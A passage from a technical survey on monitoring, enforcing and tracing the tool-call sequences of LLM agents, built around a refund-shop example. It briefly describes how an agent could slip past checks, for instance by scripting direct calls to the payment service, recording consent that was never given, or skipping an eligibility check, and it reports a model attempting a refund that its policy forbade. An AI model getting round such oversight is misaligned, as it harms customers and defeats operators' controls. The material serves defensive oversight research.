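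Checking all the rules together catches some mistakes that checking them one by one would miss. Suppose the shop adds a tool called `close_case` and forbids messages to the customer after the agent uses it. The agent closes a case and then proposes a refund. The refund breaks neither rule yet, but it would require the agent to send a message that the new rule forbids. Z3 would find no acceptable way to continue, so Agent-C would block the refund.

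After a refusal, Agent-C has the model generate another call. With an open-weight model, it can rewind the output to the tool name and sample again, penalizing the choice it just rejected. Commercial providers don't expose all the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C resends the whole prompt, which uses more tokens with each attempt. If the attempts run out, the model receives an error message that it can use in its next step. Kamath and colleagues gave the Z3 solver a two-minute limit, and the algorithm approves a call only if Z3 finds an acceptable run.

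Agent-C was tested on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service simulation. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. DynaGuard, one of the systems in the comparison, uses a second language model to judge each call against a policy written in English.

| Safeguard | Retail: kept the rules | Retail: also completed the task | Airline: kept the rules | Airline: also completed the task |
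|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

The 100% compliance rate follows largely from the design, because the harness never executes a call that the solver rejects. The figures for completed tasks are more informative, since a harness could also keep every rule by refusing every call. Agent-C did best on the retail tasks and slightly worse than AgentSpec on the airline tasks. These figures count a run as unsuccessful if it reached the right result but broke a rule along the way, so some of Agent-C's gain over the unrestricted agent may come from preventing such violations rather than from reaching the right result more often.

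The gains were smaller with stronger models. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of runs and GPT-5 in 83.7%. Agent-C raised both to 100%, while the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may break fewer rules without a safeguard.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain. In one, a customer insists on a refund to his PayPal account although he had paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply even though the policy in its prompt forbade it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

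Agent-C also checks the run when the agent tries to finish, and ends it with an error if a required notification is still missing. The proof that Agent-C's runs comply covers only those that end normally, so the shop would still have to follow up on the others.

### When enforcement costs the task

Elkoussy and Perez measured how enforcement affects the agent's work on the AgentLTL benchmark, whose twelve templates combine loops, branches and other patterns. They ran each of seven models 360 times in each of three settings. In the baseline, the harness did not intervene. Under "block-and-warn", it refused a forbidden call and explained why, but let the call through if the model repeated it unchanged in its next step. Under "soft-block", it also refused forbidden calls, but ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

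| Model | Compliance: baseline | Compliance: warn | Compliance: end run | Correct: baseline | Correct: warn | Correct: end run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
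| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

Warnings raised the compliance score of five of the seven models but lowered the share of correct answers for five. The average share still rose by about two percentage points, only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been reaching the right answer by paths that departed from the prescribed order, and it lost 23 points when the harness flagged those paths. Elkoussy and Perez say they have no principled explanation of when enforcement helps and when it hurts.

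The paper describes soft-block as the worst setting for four of the seven models, but its tables show that soft-block had the lowest compliance for three models and the fewest correct answers for five.

Ending a run does so much damage because a blocked call is often a mistake that the agent can still correct. In run B, the harness could refuse `get_order` and tell the agent to authenticate the customer first. The agent would then authenticate her, open the order and complete the refund without putting a stranger's data at risk. If the harness ended the run instead, the customer would get no refund. DeepSeek-V4-Flash satisfied 65% of the rules about branches in the baseline but only 21% under soft-block, because many runs ended before it could recover.

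Stopping a run partway through can be worse than never starting it. If the harness ends a run between `refund` and `notify`, the money has gone out but the customer doesn't know. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a transaction halfway can leave a system in an inconsistent state, and that the right response may be to undo the earlier steps or call in a person.

Block-and-warn has the opposite weakness, because a blocked call runs if the model repeats it. The models repeated a blocked call in only about 4% of cases for rules about arguments given in the prompt and about 1% for rules about the full sequence, but even 1% is too much for a payment. The shop should refuse an unchecked refund every time, tell the agent what is missing, and hand the case to a person after several failed attempts.

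The experiment is weaker evidence about rules like the shop's than its size suggests. Nearly all the blocks came from rules about arguments given in the prompt and rules about the full reference sequence, with roughly 60,000 blocks from each. Rules about the order of a single pair of calls, such as `check_eligibility` before `refund`, never triggered a block. Forcing an agent along one fixed path may therefore account for part of the lost accuracy.

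### Using the score as a training reward

A harness corrects the model on every run but doesn't change what the model tends to propose. Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. The model made 16 attempts at each of 300 tasks, which used four tools and needed three to eight calls.

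The score suits this purpose because it gives partial credit. An attempt that gets the order right and one number wrong earns more than an attempt that gets everything wrong, so the model has something to learn from before it can complete the task. Since an inactive agent can also score well, the researchers combined three measures:

$$R = 0.5\,C + 0.25\,A + 0.25\,e^{-d}$$

$C$ is the compliance score, $A$ measures whether the answer is correct, and $d$ is the edit distance from the reference path. The last term equals 1 when the path matches the reference exactly and shrinks as $d$ increases.

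The training tasks excluded two patterns, one that repeats a step until a total reaches a target and one that chooses between two tools at each step. On 39 tasks built from these patterns, the number of correct tasks rose from 3 to 18 (7.7% to 46.2%), and compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803. On another 39 tasks, with familiar patterns but new tool names, the number of correct tasks rose from 9 to 24. The model therefore seems to have learned something more general than particular sequences of tool names.

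On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 13% to 57%, while the average number of calls fell from about 50 to 9. The untrained model often cycled through the tools without making progress.

Accuracy on the hardest template, which combines nested loops with branches, stayed at zero after training. On a simpler nested-loop task, it fell from 86% to 14%, though on only seven examples. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the untrained model had passed with very short traces that skipped the inner loop, while the trained model attempted the loop and failed.

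These results come from one small model, and because half of the reward came from other measures, they don't show how much the compliance score contributed by itself. Training also can't guarantee that any single run will follow the rules. With a compliance score of 0.80 on new patterns, the model still broke some rules, so a trained refund agent would need the same check before each payment, although the check might intervene less often.

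Both the enforcement and the training experiments used the benchmark's arithmetic tools, which never fail, always return the same result and change nothing outside the run. The experiments therefore don't test how an agent responds when the payment service goes down between two steps, when a customer's request fits two different orders, or when someone tries to persuade it to abandon the procedure. They also can't measure the damage from an interrupted transaction. Elkoussy and Perez leave open whether the gains carry over to such conditions.

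### Several agents without a shared order

Prefix checking assumes a single ordered list of actions. Such a list can be misleading when several agents work in parallel and exchange messages. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a team of coding agents. One agent runs tests on a proposed change, another looks for security problems, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge the change into the main code.

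Suppose the tests pass and the testing agent reports this to the committer. Another test then fails, and the testing agent sends an update, but the committer merges the change before the update arrives. A log sorted by send time lists the failure before the merge, so a checker using that log would find a violation, even though the committer had no information about the failure when it decided to merge.

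Bollig's Causal Past Logic evaluates a rule only over events that could have influenced the decision. An event belongs to the causal past of a decision if it happened earlier on the same agent, or if a chain of delivered messages connects it to the decision. The committer's rule about the tests is:

$$@\text{TestRunner}\big((\text{status} \neq \text{failed} \wedge \text{status} \neq \text{pending})\ \mathsf{S}\ \text{status} = \text{passed}\big)$$

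The symbol @TestRunner shifts evaluation to the testing agent's latest event that the committer could know about, and $\mathsf{S}$ means "since". The rule requires that the tests passed at some point, with no failure and no new round of testing since then. A second condition requires the result to be for the version of the code being merged, so a pass for an earlier version can't justify the merge.

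Each agent uses a vector clock, a list with one counter for every agent, to track what information could have reached it. Every message carries the sender's counters, and the receiver keeps the higher value for each agent. Suppose the testing agent's third event is sending the report that the tests passed, its fourth is recording the failure, and its fifth is sending the update. When the committer makes its decision, its counter for the testing agent is 3, so the rule uses the testing agent's state at event 3, which is a pass. Once the second message arrives, the counter rises to 5 and the rule blocks any further merge. Bollig proved that this procedure gives the same verdict as the formal definition of the logic, and checked the main steps of the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

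In Bollig's benchmark with four participants, the check took only about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to send messages, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, the added data rose from 1.1 kilobytes with two participants to 17 kilobytes with 32 participants. Bollig also asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to write two small workflows with such rules, three times each. All six final versions worked, although in one attempt the coding agent first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history and corrected the mistake only after its own tests failed. These results don't show how the method performs in a company's live system.

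The logic establishes whether an agent acted correctly on what it could know, which is what matters when assigning blame, but it does not prevent the faulty merge. The refund shop would face the same problem if it split the work between an eligibility agent and a payment agent, since an approval could be withdrawn while the payment was going out. For payments, the shop should make the second agent request a fresh verdict and keep the order unchanged until the refund is complete. This adds some waiting time but prevents the approval from changing during the payment.

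### Actions and rules outside the check

Guarantees of this kind cover only the rules someone wrote and the events that reach the checker. A harness that perfectly enforced the shop's original four rules would still approve a refund paid before authentication. Rules about individual calls also don't catch an agent that pursues a harmful aim through permitted steps. Detecting that requires a monitor that judges the whole run.

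An agent may also act in ways that the checker doesn't recognize. If the refund agent can run Python, it could write a script that contacts the payment service directly. The harness would receive only a call to the Python interpreter, so no rule about `refund` would apply. AgentSpec's rules for code are meant to catch this by inspecting the program before it runs. One rule checks for both a request to a website outside an approved list and a command that outputs the content. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. A safer approach for the shop is to store the payment service's password where the agent can't access it, so that the agent can pay only through `refund`.

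The information that rules rely on can also be out of date or false. Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else changes the shop's data while Agent-C checks a call, but an employee might cancel the order during the check. For actions that need the customer's consent, the researchers added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records the approval in the trace. If the agent calls it without asking the customer, the rule is still satisfied. A confirmation button on the shop's website would provide stronger evidence of consent, because the customer has to press it herself.

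The harness should log the calls it blocks, because they never reach the payment ledger. A sudden rise in blocked refunds may be the first sign that a change to the agent's instructions has caused it to skip the eligibility check.

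## Recording production runs as comparable sequences of actions

A harness that blocks bad calls needs a record of the current run only until the run ends, but the shop should keep the record longer. If a customer complains next month, someone will want to know whether the mistake in run C was isolated or had become common by then, and the payment ledger and final replies can't show that.

### What a record needs to contain

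The table lists what the shop should store about each action, with an analysis that fails if the item is missing.

| Item | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Reassembling a run, and so every check on order |
| Parent identifier | Matching a helper agent's call to the agent that delegated the work |
| Position, start time, end time | Telling a check that finished before the refund from one still running when the money went out |
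| Tool name | Any rule about which tool comes first |
| Arguments | Noticing that the agent checked order 4417 and refunded order 4418 |
| Result | Noticing a refund that followed the verdict "not eligible" |
| Error | Telling a double payment from a retry after a failed one |
| Approvals and blocked calls | Finding refunds that went out without a manager's consent |
| Versions of model, prompt and harness | Dating the change that made the agent skip the check |

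A provider can put a new model behind an old name, so the shop should store both the name it requested and the name of the model that answered.

### A large study without run identifiers

Anthropic has more records of working agents than almost anyone, but a missing identifier limited what it could learn from them. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on data from late 2025 and early 2026 from its public API, through which customers' own agents send requests to its models, and from Claude Code, its coding agent.

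Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so it studied a sample of 998,481 tool calls one at a time. Claude classified each call using the instructions and conversation history that came with it. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Because Anthropic could not reconstruct the sequences these calls belonged to, the study doesn't show how often deployed agents take an irreversible step without the check that should come first.

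Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic also recorded interruptions, which rose from 5% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Many experienced users apparently watch the work and step in when needed, although they may also be giving the agent harder tasks. Without the interruption data, the drop in step-by-step approval would suggest that people stop paying attention.

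Even a complete session record omits events outside the session. Anthropic couldn't tell whether a customer's software carried out a trade that Claude ordered, or whether someone reviewed the work later. Several of the riskiest groups of calls appear to be security tests. Privacy rules also kept the researchers from reading the underlying data. Where they could check Claude's labels, some indicated human involvement when there was none, so they treat the human involvement figures as upper bounds. The shop can more easily check what happened because it owns both the agent's records and the ledger.

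### A run as a tree of spans

Engineers usually store such records as spans. A span describes one operation, with a name, a start and end time, attributes, and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. The spans of a run form a tree.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, publishes names and attributes for the spans of AI systems. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, `invoke_agent` stands for one invocation of an agent, `execute_tool` for one tool call, and `chat` for one request to the model. Run C might look like this:

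```
invoke_agent refund-agent       0.0–9.4 s   conversation 882, version 31
├── chat model-x                0.0–1.3 s   requests authenticate
├── execute_tool authenticate   1.3–1.6 s   customer 2051: confirmed
├── chat model-x                1.6–2.8 s   requests get_order
├── execute_tool get_order      2.8–3.0 s   order 4417: kettle, $48
├── chat model-x                3.0–4.9 s   requests refund
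├── execute_tool refund         4.9–6.1 s   order 4417, $48: paid
├── chat model-x                6.1–7.2 s   requests notify
├── execute_tool notify         7.2–7.5 s   customer 2051: sent
└── chat model-x                7.5–9.4 s   writes the reply
```

The `execute_tool` spans, read from top to bottom, show the four calls of run C, which a program can test against the shop's rules.

The missing `check_eligibility` span suggests that the agent skipped the check, but the tool may not produce spans, or the span may have been lost. A practitioners' post published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, recommends sending spans in the background so that tools never wait for the monitoring system. If that system is down, the company loses data but the agent keeps working. This trade-off is sensible for debugging, but a lost span can make run A look like run C. The post also recommends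 a separate append-only log of every tool call and approval decision. The shop should use that log to establish violations, and number the calls so that a jump from 2 to 4 reveals a lost entry.

A single run can also be recorded as several trees. If a customer authenticates in her first message and asks for a refund an hour later, the harness invokes the agent twice, and the second tree contains a refund with no authentication. OpenTelemetry has a conversation identifier for linking such trees, and the monitoring company Honeycomb requires it on every span that its agent view displays. Calls to tools on other servers can also split a run. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the server starts an unrelated tree unless the agent passes along its trace identifier.

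When several agents share a task, an `invoke_workflow` span can sit above their `invoke_agent` spans. The shop would need one if it split the work between an eligibility agent and a payment agent. CrewAI has a separate concept for a group of agents and should report `invoke_workflow`, but ADK uses an agent to coordinate the others and reports `invoke_agent` instead. The same process therefore has a different span tree in each framework, and counts of agent invocations would not be comparable between them.

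OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. In May 2026 their status was "Development", with no public date for a stable version, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an article by the database vendor Greptime. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), also a vendor's article, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June. They were still in development on 21 August, and the new repository had no official release.

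Version 1.41 of the conventions added `invoke_workflow` and required each `execute_tool` span's name to include the tool's name. After such an update, a count of spans named exactly `execute_tool` could drop to zero even though the agent behaved as before. The shop should store the conventions' version with each trace and translate the names into its own fixed set.

### What to keep

OpenTelemetry leaves out message content by default and warns that this content is likely to include personal data. Software can instead attach the content to the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the span. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, because companies can then give the content its own access rules and deletion dates.

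Content also takes up a lot of space because the harness normally resends the conversation history with every model request. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation ends at 50,000 tokens, but storing the history on every `chat` span takes 1,275,000 tokens.

The shop has to record some content. Its four rules need only tool names, but matching each refund to a check of the same order requires the order number and the verdict. The shop can store those values and leave out the conversation. It can also replace each order number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. The same number always produces the same code, so a reviewer can still see if the agent checked one order and refunded another. Storing the full result of `get_order` would copy customers' purchases into a system that more employees can open.

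Many companies save money by keeping only a sample of traces, but a sample can easily miss rare paths. Suppose the shop handles 100,000 runs a month and ten of them follow a dangerous path. If it keeps a random 1% of runs, there is about a 90% chance that it keeps none of the ten. Sampling individual spans is worse, because a run that loses its eligibility span looks like a violation.

The shop could instead decide at the end of each run whether to keep it, saving every run with a refund, an error or a blocked call and a random share of the rest. It would then have to correct for the unequal shares when estimating how common something was. But this method favours the kinds of trouble the shop already expects. A better way to save space is to keep the tool names, order, errors and versions for every run and sample only the bulky content.

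Anthropic's API study sampled calls rather than runs, so it overrepresents agents that make many calls. If customers ran equal numbers of 5-call refund tasks and 50-call coding tasks, ten out of every eleven sampled calls would come from coding. To protect privacy, the study also left out groups of similar actions that came from too few customers, which removed some of the rarest uses.

The law limits this choice for some agents. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't specify whether an agent's log must include the arguments of every tool call. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that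 supply and use such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, but an ordinary refund agent probably would not.

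### Reducing actions to activities

Even complete traces can be hard to compare, because the same action may appear under different names. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its recognized file edits with a dedicated editing tool in a generic harness, and 92% in Claude Code. Comparing tool names across these runs would mostly measure the change of harness.

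Analysts therefore reduce each action to an activity, a category such as search, edit or test. Badertdinov and Golubev wrote a parser that does this with fixed rules. It reads each tool call together with its output and assigns four attributes:

- **Primary operation:** one of ten categories, including searching, reading a file, changing a file and running tests.
- **Target file role:** whether the action concerns test files, other files or both.
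- **Mutation type:** whether the action creates, edits or deletes a file, or does a mixture of these.
- **Read mode:** whether the agent opens a file or continues through one it was already viewing.

For example, the shell command `sed -n '40,80p' refunds.py` prints lines 40 to 80 of `refunds.py`. The parser should label it as a direct read of a non-test file, with no mutation. The harness may record only a call to `bash`, the same record it would make if the agent deleted the file.

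The researchers applied the parser to 143,209 benchmark runs of coding agents and found large differences in working style between agents with similar success rates. To test the parser, they had six language models independently label 500 actions from runs that had not been used to write its rules. A label became the reference if at least five models agreed on it. The parser matched the reference for 82.4% of primary operations, 77.0% of file roles, 68.8% of mutation types and 96.6% of read modes.

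The parser's 68.8% match rate for mutation type probably covers only some of the 500 actions, such as those that changed a file. If it covered nearly all of them, the parser could not have matched all four attributes for 77.5% of the actions with a reference label for each. The sample was chosen to include many uncommon actions, so the error rate in ordinary runs may differ. No human labelled the actions, so the test would miss any mistake that the parser and the models both make.

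Small error rates add up over a sequence. If the parser labelled each operation correctly 82.4% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get every step right in 38% of five-step runs and 2% of twenty-step runs. Comparing whole sequences would then turn up many apparently rare paths that are common paths with mislabelled steps.

Random parser errors also make real differences look smaller. Suppose 30% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones end without a test after the last edit. If the parser gets this wrong in one run out of five, the analyst will see 38% and 26%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

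A parser with fixed rules tends to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of command. More data won't correct this error, which can make models appear to differ when they don't. GPT-5.6 Sol makes 72% of its recognized edits through short Python scripts, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 5. If the parser misses some of those scripts, GPT-5.6 Sol will appear to edit less than it does.

Some statistics depend heavily on a single label. Badertdinov and Golubev measure an agent's "unproductive tail" by counting its actions after the last successful edit to a non-test file or the last passing test, whichever comes later. If the edit comes later and the parser misses it, the count starts from the previous edit or passing test, perhaps twenty actions earlier. The audit checked individual labels but did not validate measures like this one. The researchers treat their counts of edits to non-test files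 as rough indicators because the counts depend on the parser's weaker attributes.

Most of the refund agent's tools already have clear meanings, so the shop needs a parser only for general tools such as a shell or a browser. The larger risk is choosing categories that are too broad. If the shop labelled both `get_order` and `check_eligibility` as "read", a run with two order lookups and no eligibility check would look the same as run A. The categories must preserve every distinction the rules depend on. The shop should also keep the raw records so that it can relabel old runs when it improves the categories.

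### Which result fed which action

A list in time order shows what came before an action, but not what the action used. Suppose the customer who bought several kettles has her agent open orders 4410, 4417 and 4432, and the agent then refunds 4417. The refund used nothing from the call just before it, which opened order 4432.

Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, present a prototype that reconstructs these dependencies from ordinary traces. It builds a graph with one kind of node for tool calls and another for the data they use or produce. From each result $e_j$, it extracts a set of keys $K(e_j)$, such as identifiers, file names and web addresses. It then links that result to a later call $a_i$ if the call's arguments mention one of the keys:

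$$e_j \to a_i \quad\text{if}\quad K(e_j) \cap \text{refs}(\text{args}_i) \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and }\ j < i$$

Here $\text{refs}(\text{args}_i)$ is the set of references in the arguments of call $i$. The refund's arguments include order 4417, so the program links it to the second lookup and not the third.

Exact matching misses values that the agent calculated itself, such as a price minus the restocking fee, so AgentTrails also stores weaker clues, such as shared search terms or column names, as candidate links. A language model reviews the draft graph and proposes changes. AgentTrails accepts a change only if it refers to existing nodes, follows chronological order and connects calls to data. A link can pass these checks and still be wrong, so AgentTrails marks which links came from exact matches and which from the model.

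Even an exact match shows only where a value could have come from. If the customer typed "4417" in her message, the agent may have copied the number from there, but the graph would still link the refund to the lookup.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate the system on a physics problem about the energy levels of a hypothetical hydrogen atom. In the graph, several independent quantities feed into one constant, which feeds two separate energy calculations that both lead to the final answer. The calls for these steps are scattered through the log. The system can also merge the graphs of several runs by grouping calls with similar tools, data and surroundings. Among three gene-analysis runs, the highest-scoring one took a direct route and the others took detours, but three runs are too few to show that detours lower the score.

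The researchers hand-labeled 234 true dependencies in ten traces and call their first results promising, but they give no accuracy figures. They also haven't tested the system on very long traces or large collections.

The shop can avoid reconstructing its most important dependency. `check_eligibility` could return a receipt number tied to the order and the approved amount, and `refund` could require that number as an argument. The trace would then show which check justified which payment, and `refund` could reject any call without a valid receipt number.

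## Recovering the usual paths from traces and flagging unusual runs

Once the shop has recorded its agent's runs as comparable sequences, it can work out which paths the agent usually takes and which runs depart from them, without outcome labels or written rules. Most of the methods come from process mining, the analysis of software logs to learn how organisations work.

### Discovery and conformance checking

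Process miners start from an event log. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes the log as a collection of cases, each a sequence of events from one observed execution of a process. For the refund shop, a case is one run and an event is one tool call.

Process discovery builds a model from a log, while conformance checking compares a log with an existing model. Elkoussy and Perez adapt conformance checking to agents by scoring traces against written rules. A team without written rules can discover a model from last month's runs and check this month's runs against it.

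Someone has usually designed a business process, so a mismatch between the log and the process model suggests a mistake. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) points out that nobody defines an agent's process in advance, because it emerges from the LLM's decisions. A process model discovered from the agent's traces therefore describes the agent's habits, and a mismatch shows only that a run differs from them.

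Process miners judge a model mainly by its fitness, which is how much of the log the model can reproduce, and its precision, which is how much of the behavior the model allows occurs in the log. A model that allows every activity in every order has perfect fitness, but the shop can't learn anything from it. Process miners call it a flower model because in a diagram the activities surround a central point like petals.

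Standard mining algorithms often produce something close to a flower model from agent traces, because they loosen the model to fit each departure in the log. In run B, the agent opens an order before authenticating the customer, and in run C, it skips the eligibility check. A miner could summarise runs A, B and C as "`authenticate` and `get_order` in either order, then perhaps `check_eligibility`, then `refund` and `notify`". That model also allows an agent to open the order first and then skip the check, which happened in none of the three runs. With dozens of activities and thousands of different runs, the model allows almost any sequence of activities.

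*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three standard miners on ten public datasets. The Inductive Miner reproduced practically every run, but its precision was between 0.10 and 0.46. The Heuristic Miner's precision ranged from 0.20 to 0.80 and was highest on telecom customer service, where the tasks constrain the agent most. The Alpha Miner instead had low fitness, at most 0.63.

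### Building an automaton from traces

Cho and colleagues propose a simpler method that produces an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves (transitions) between them. Suppose 80 of the shop's 100 runs follow the path of run A, 10 follow run B and 10 follow run C.

The algorithm first arranges the runs in a prefix tree, in which runs share a branch until their calls differ. Runs A and C share `authenticate` and `get_order` and then split, while run B has its own branch from the start. The tree has 13 states, including the starting point. It accepts only the three observed paths and their beginnings, so it would reject any new path.

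The algorithm then merges all states reached by the same activity. For example, the tree has one `get_order` state on the branch that runs A and C share and another on run B's branch. The algorithm combines these into a single state and adds up how often each activity followed them. The result always has one state per activity plus the starting state, for a total of six here.

Merging lets the automaton follow new runs, but it also creates paths that no run took. Because `get_order` follows `authenticate` in run A and `authenticate` follows `get_order` in run B, the automaton allows an agent to alternate between the two forever.

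Finally, the algorithm drops any transition that occurs only once in the whole log, unless its state has no other exit. It drops nothing in this example, because every transition occurs at least ten times. If only one run had followed the path of run C, the algorithm would have dropped the transition from `get_order` to `refund`, but two such runs would have been enough to keep it.

The finished automaton is a table showing which activities directly follow each activity. Process miners have used such tables for years, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the method suits agents because an agent has few kinds of action, so there are enough observations of each state for reliable estimates.

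The researchers also calculate how many runs the shop needs before it has probably seen every transition. If the runs are independent, the automaton has $r$ transitions and each occurs in at least a share $p$ of runs, the chance of missing one is at most $\delta$ after

$$N \geq \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

runs. The shop's automaton has nine transitions. If the rarest occurs in 1% of runs, about 520 runs give a 95% chance of seeing them all. A transition that occurs in one run in 10,000 would raise this to about 52,000.

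### Scoring a run

A run's replay fitness is $k/T$, where $T$ is the number of calls in the run and $k$ is the number of those calls for which the automaton has a transition. Runs A, B and C all have a fitness of 1 because the shop built the automaton from them.

The surprise score also takes account of how common each transition is. Let $C(q,a)$ be the number of times activity $a$ followed state $q$ in the log, and let $m$ be the number of different activities. The estimated probability of $a$ is:

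$$\hat P(a \mid q) = \frac{C(q,a)+1}{\sum_{a'} C(q,a') + m}$$

The added 1 gives a small probability to transitions the shop has never seen. If the agent makes call $a_t$ from state $q_t$, the surprise of that call is $s_t = -\log_2 \hat P(a_t \mid q_t)$. The surprise of a run, which Cho and colleagues call its cross-entropy, is the average over its calls:

$$S = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T}{T}$$

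The unit is the bit. A call with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit to the sum, and a call with probability 1/8 adds 3. These are the values for the shop's 100 runs:

| State | Next call | Count | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `authenticate` | 90 | 91/105 | 0.21 |
| Start | `get_order` | 10 | 11/105 | 3.25 |
| `authenticate` | `get_order` | 90 | 91/105 | 0.21 |
| `authenticate` | `check_eligibility` | 10 | 11/105 | 3.25 |
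| `get_order` | `check_eligibility` | 80 | 81/105 | 0.37 |
| `get_order` | `refund` | 10 | 11/105 | 3.25 |
| `get_order` | `authenticate` | 10 | 11/105 | 3.25 |
| `check_eligibility` | `refund` | 90 | 91/95 | 0.06 |
| `refund` | `notify` | 100 | 101/105 | 0.06 |

The next table gives scores for the three paths, then for three runs that were not in the log. One of those runs is for the customer who had bought the same kettle four times, and in it the agent called `get_order` four times in a row.

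| Run | Fitness | Surprise (bits per call) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | 0.18 | Kept the rules |
| Run B | 1 | 1.98 | Opened the order before authenticating |
| Run C | 1 | 0.93 | Paid without checking eligibility |
| Kettle customer | 0.63 | 2.63 | Kept the rules |
| `get_order`, `check_eligibility`, `refund`, `notify` | 1 | 0.94 | Never authenticated the customer |
| Run A, stopped after `refund` | 1 | 0.21 | Never told the customer |

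Runs B and C have higher surprise scores than run A, so a reviewer who starts with the highest scores will find B and C. But the harmless kettle run scores highest, because it repeats a lookup and no run in the log does. Run B also scores twice as high as run C, although their paths are equally rare, because swapping two calls produces three unusual transitions and skipping a call produces one.

Averaging can also hide a single bad step in a long run. If run C's jump to `refund` came among 49 ordinary calls at 0.18 bits each, the average would be only 0.24 bits. This gives Cho and colleagues reason to record the largest single surprise in each run as well as the average.

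### When a shortcut becomes normal

Suppose a change to the agent's instructions reverses the proportions, so that 80 runs skip the eligibility check and only 10 follow run A. If the shop rebuilds its automaton from these runs, `refund` has a probability of 81/105 after `get_order`, and `check_eligibility` has 11/105. Run C now scores 0.21 and run A scores 0.80, which makes the correct run the anomaly.

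The shop can catch the change by scoring new runs with the old automaton. Their average surprise would rise sharply in the week of the change. This works only if the old runs were acceptable, which can't be determined from the automaton.

### Steps the automaton forgets

The run that never authenticated the customer has perfect fitness because each of its transitions occurs somewhere in the log. Run B began with `get_order`, and run A went from `get_order` to `check_eligibility`. After the algorithm merges the two `get_order` states, the automaton no longer records whether the agent authenticated the customer. The prefix tree would have rejected this run because no run in the log began with those two calls.

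Cho and colleagues acknowledge that replay depends only on adjacent pairs. Elsewhere they write that runs with the same calls in a different order end up in distinct states, but runs A and B occupy the same state from the third call onward. They also tried surprise scores conditioned on the last two activities, which on average made their prediction of failures slightly worse. Two activities would not be enough for the shop, because the authentication may have happened many calls earlier. The shop needs a rule that tracks earlier events, such as the temporal formula for authentication.

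The automaton also accepts a run that stops at any point, so the last run in the table, where the agent pays the refund and then stops without finishing, looks almost as ordinary as run A. The shop can fix this by adding an "end" activity to every sequence. A run that ends straight after `refund` would then contain a transition the shop has never seen.

Cho and colleagues tested how well the automaton detects altered runs. It rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of runs whose activities had been shuffled. Shuffling is an easy test because one unseen pair is enough for rejection, and a long shuffled run almost always contains one. The automaton was worse at detecting a single deleted activity, rejecting 98% of these runs on one coding dataset but only 61% on telecom customer service. The deletion result matters most for finding skipped checks, since run C is run A with one activity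 deleted.

### Does an unusual path predict failure?

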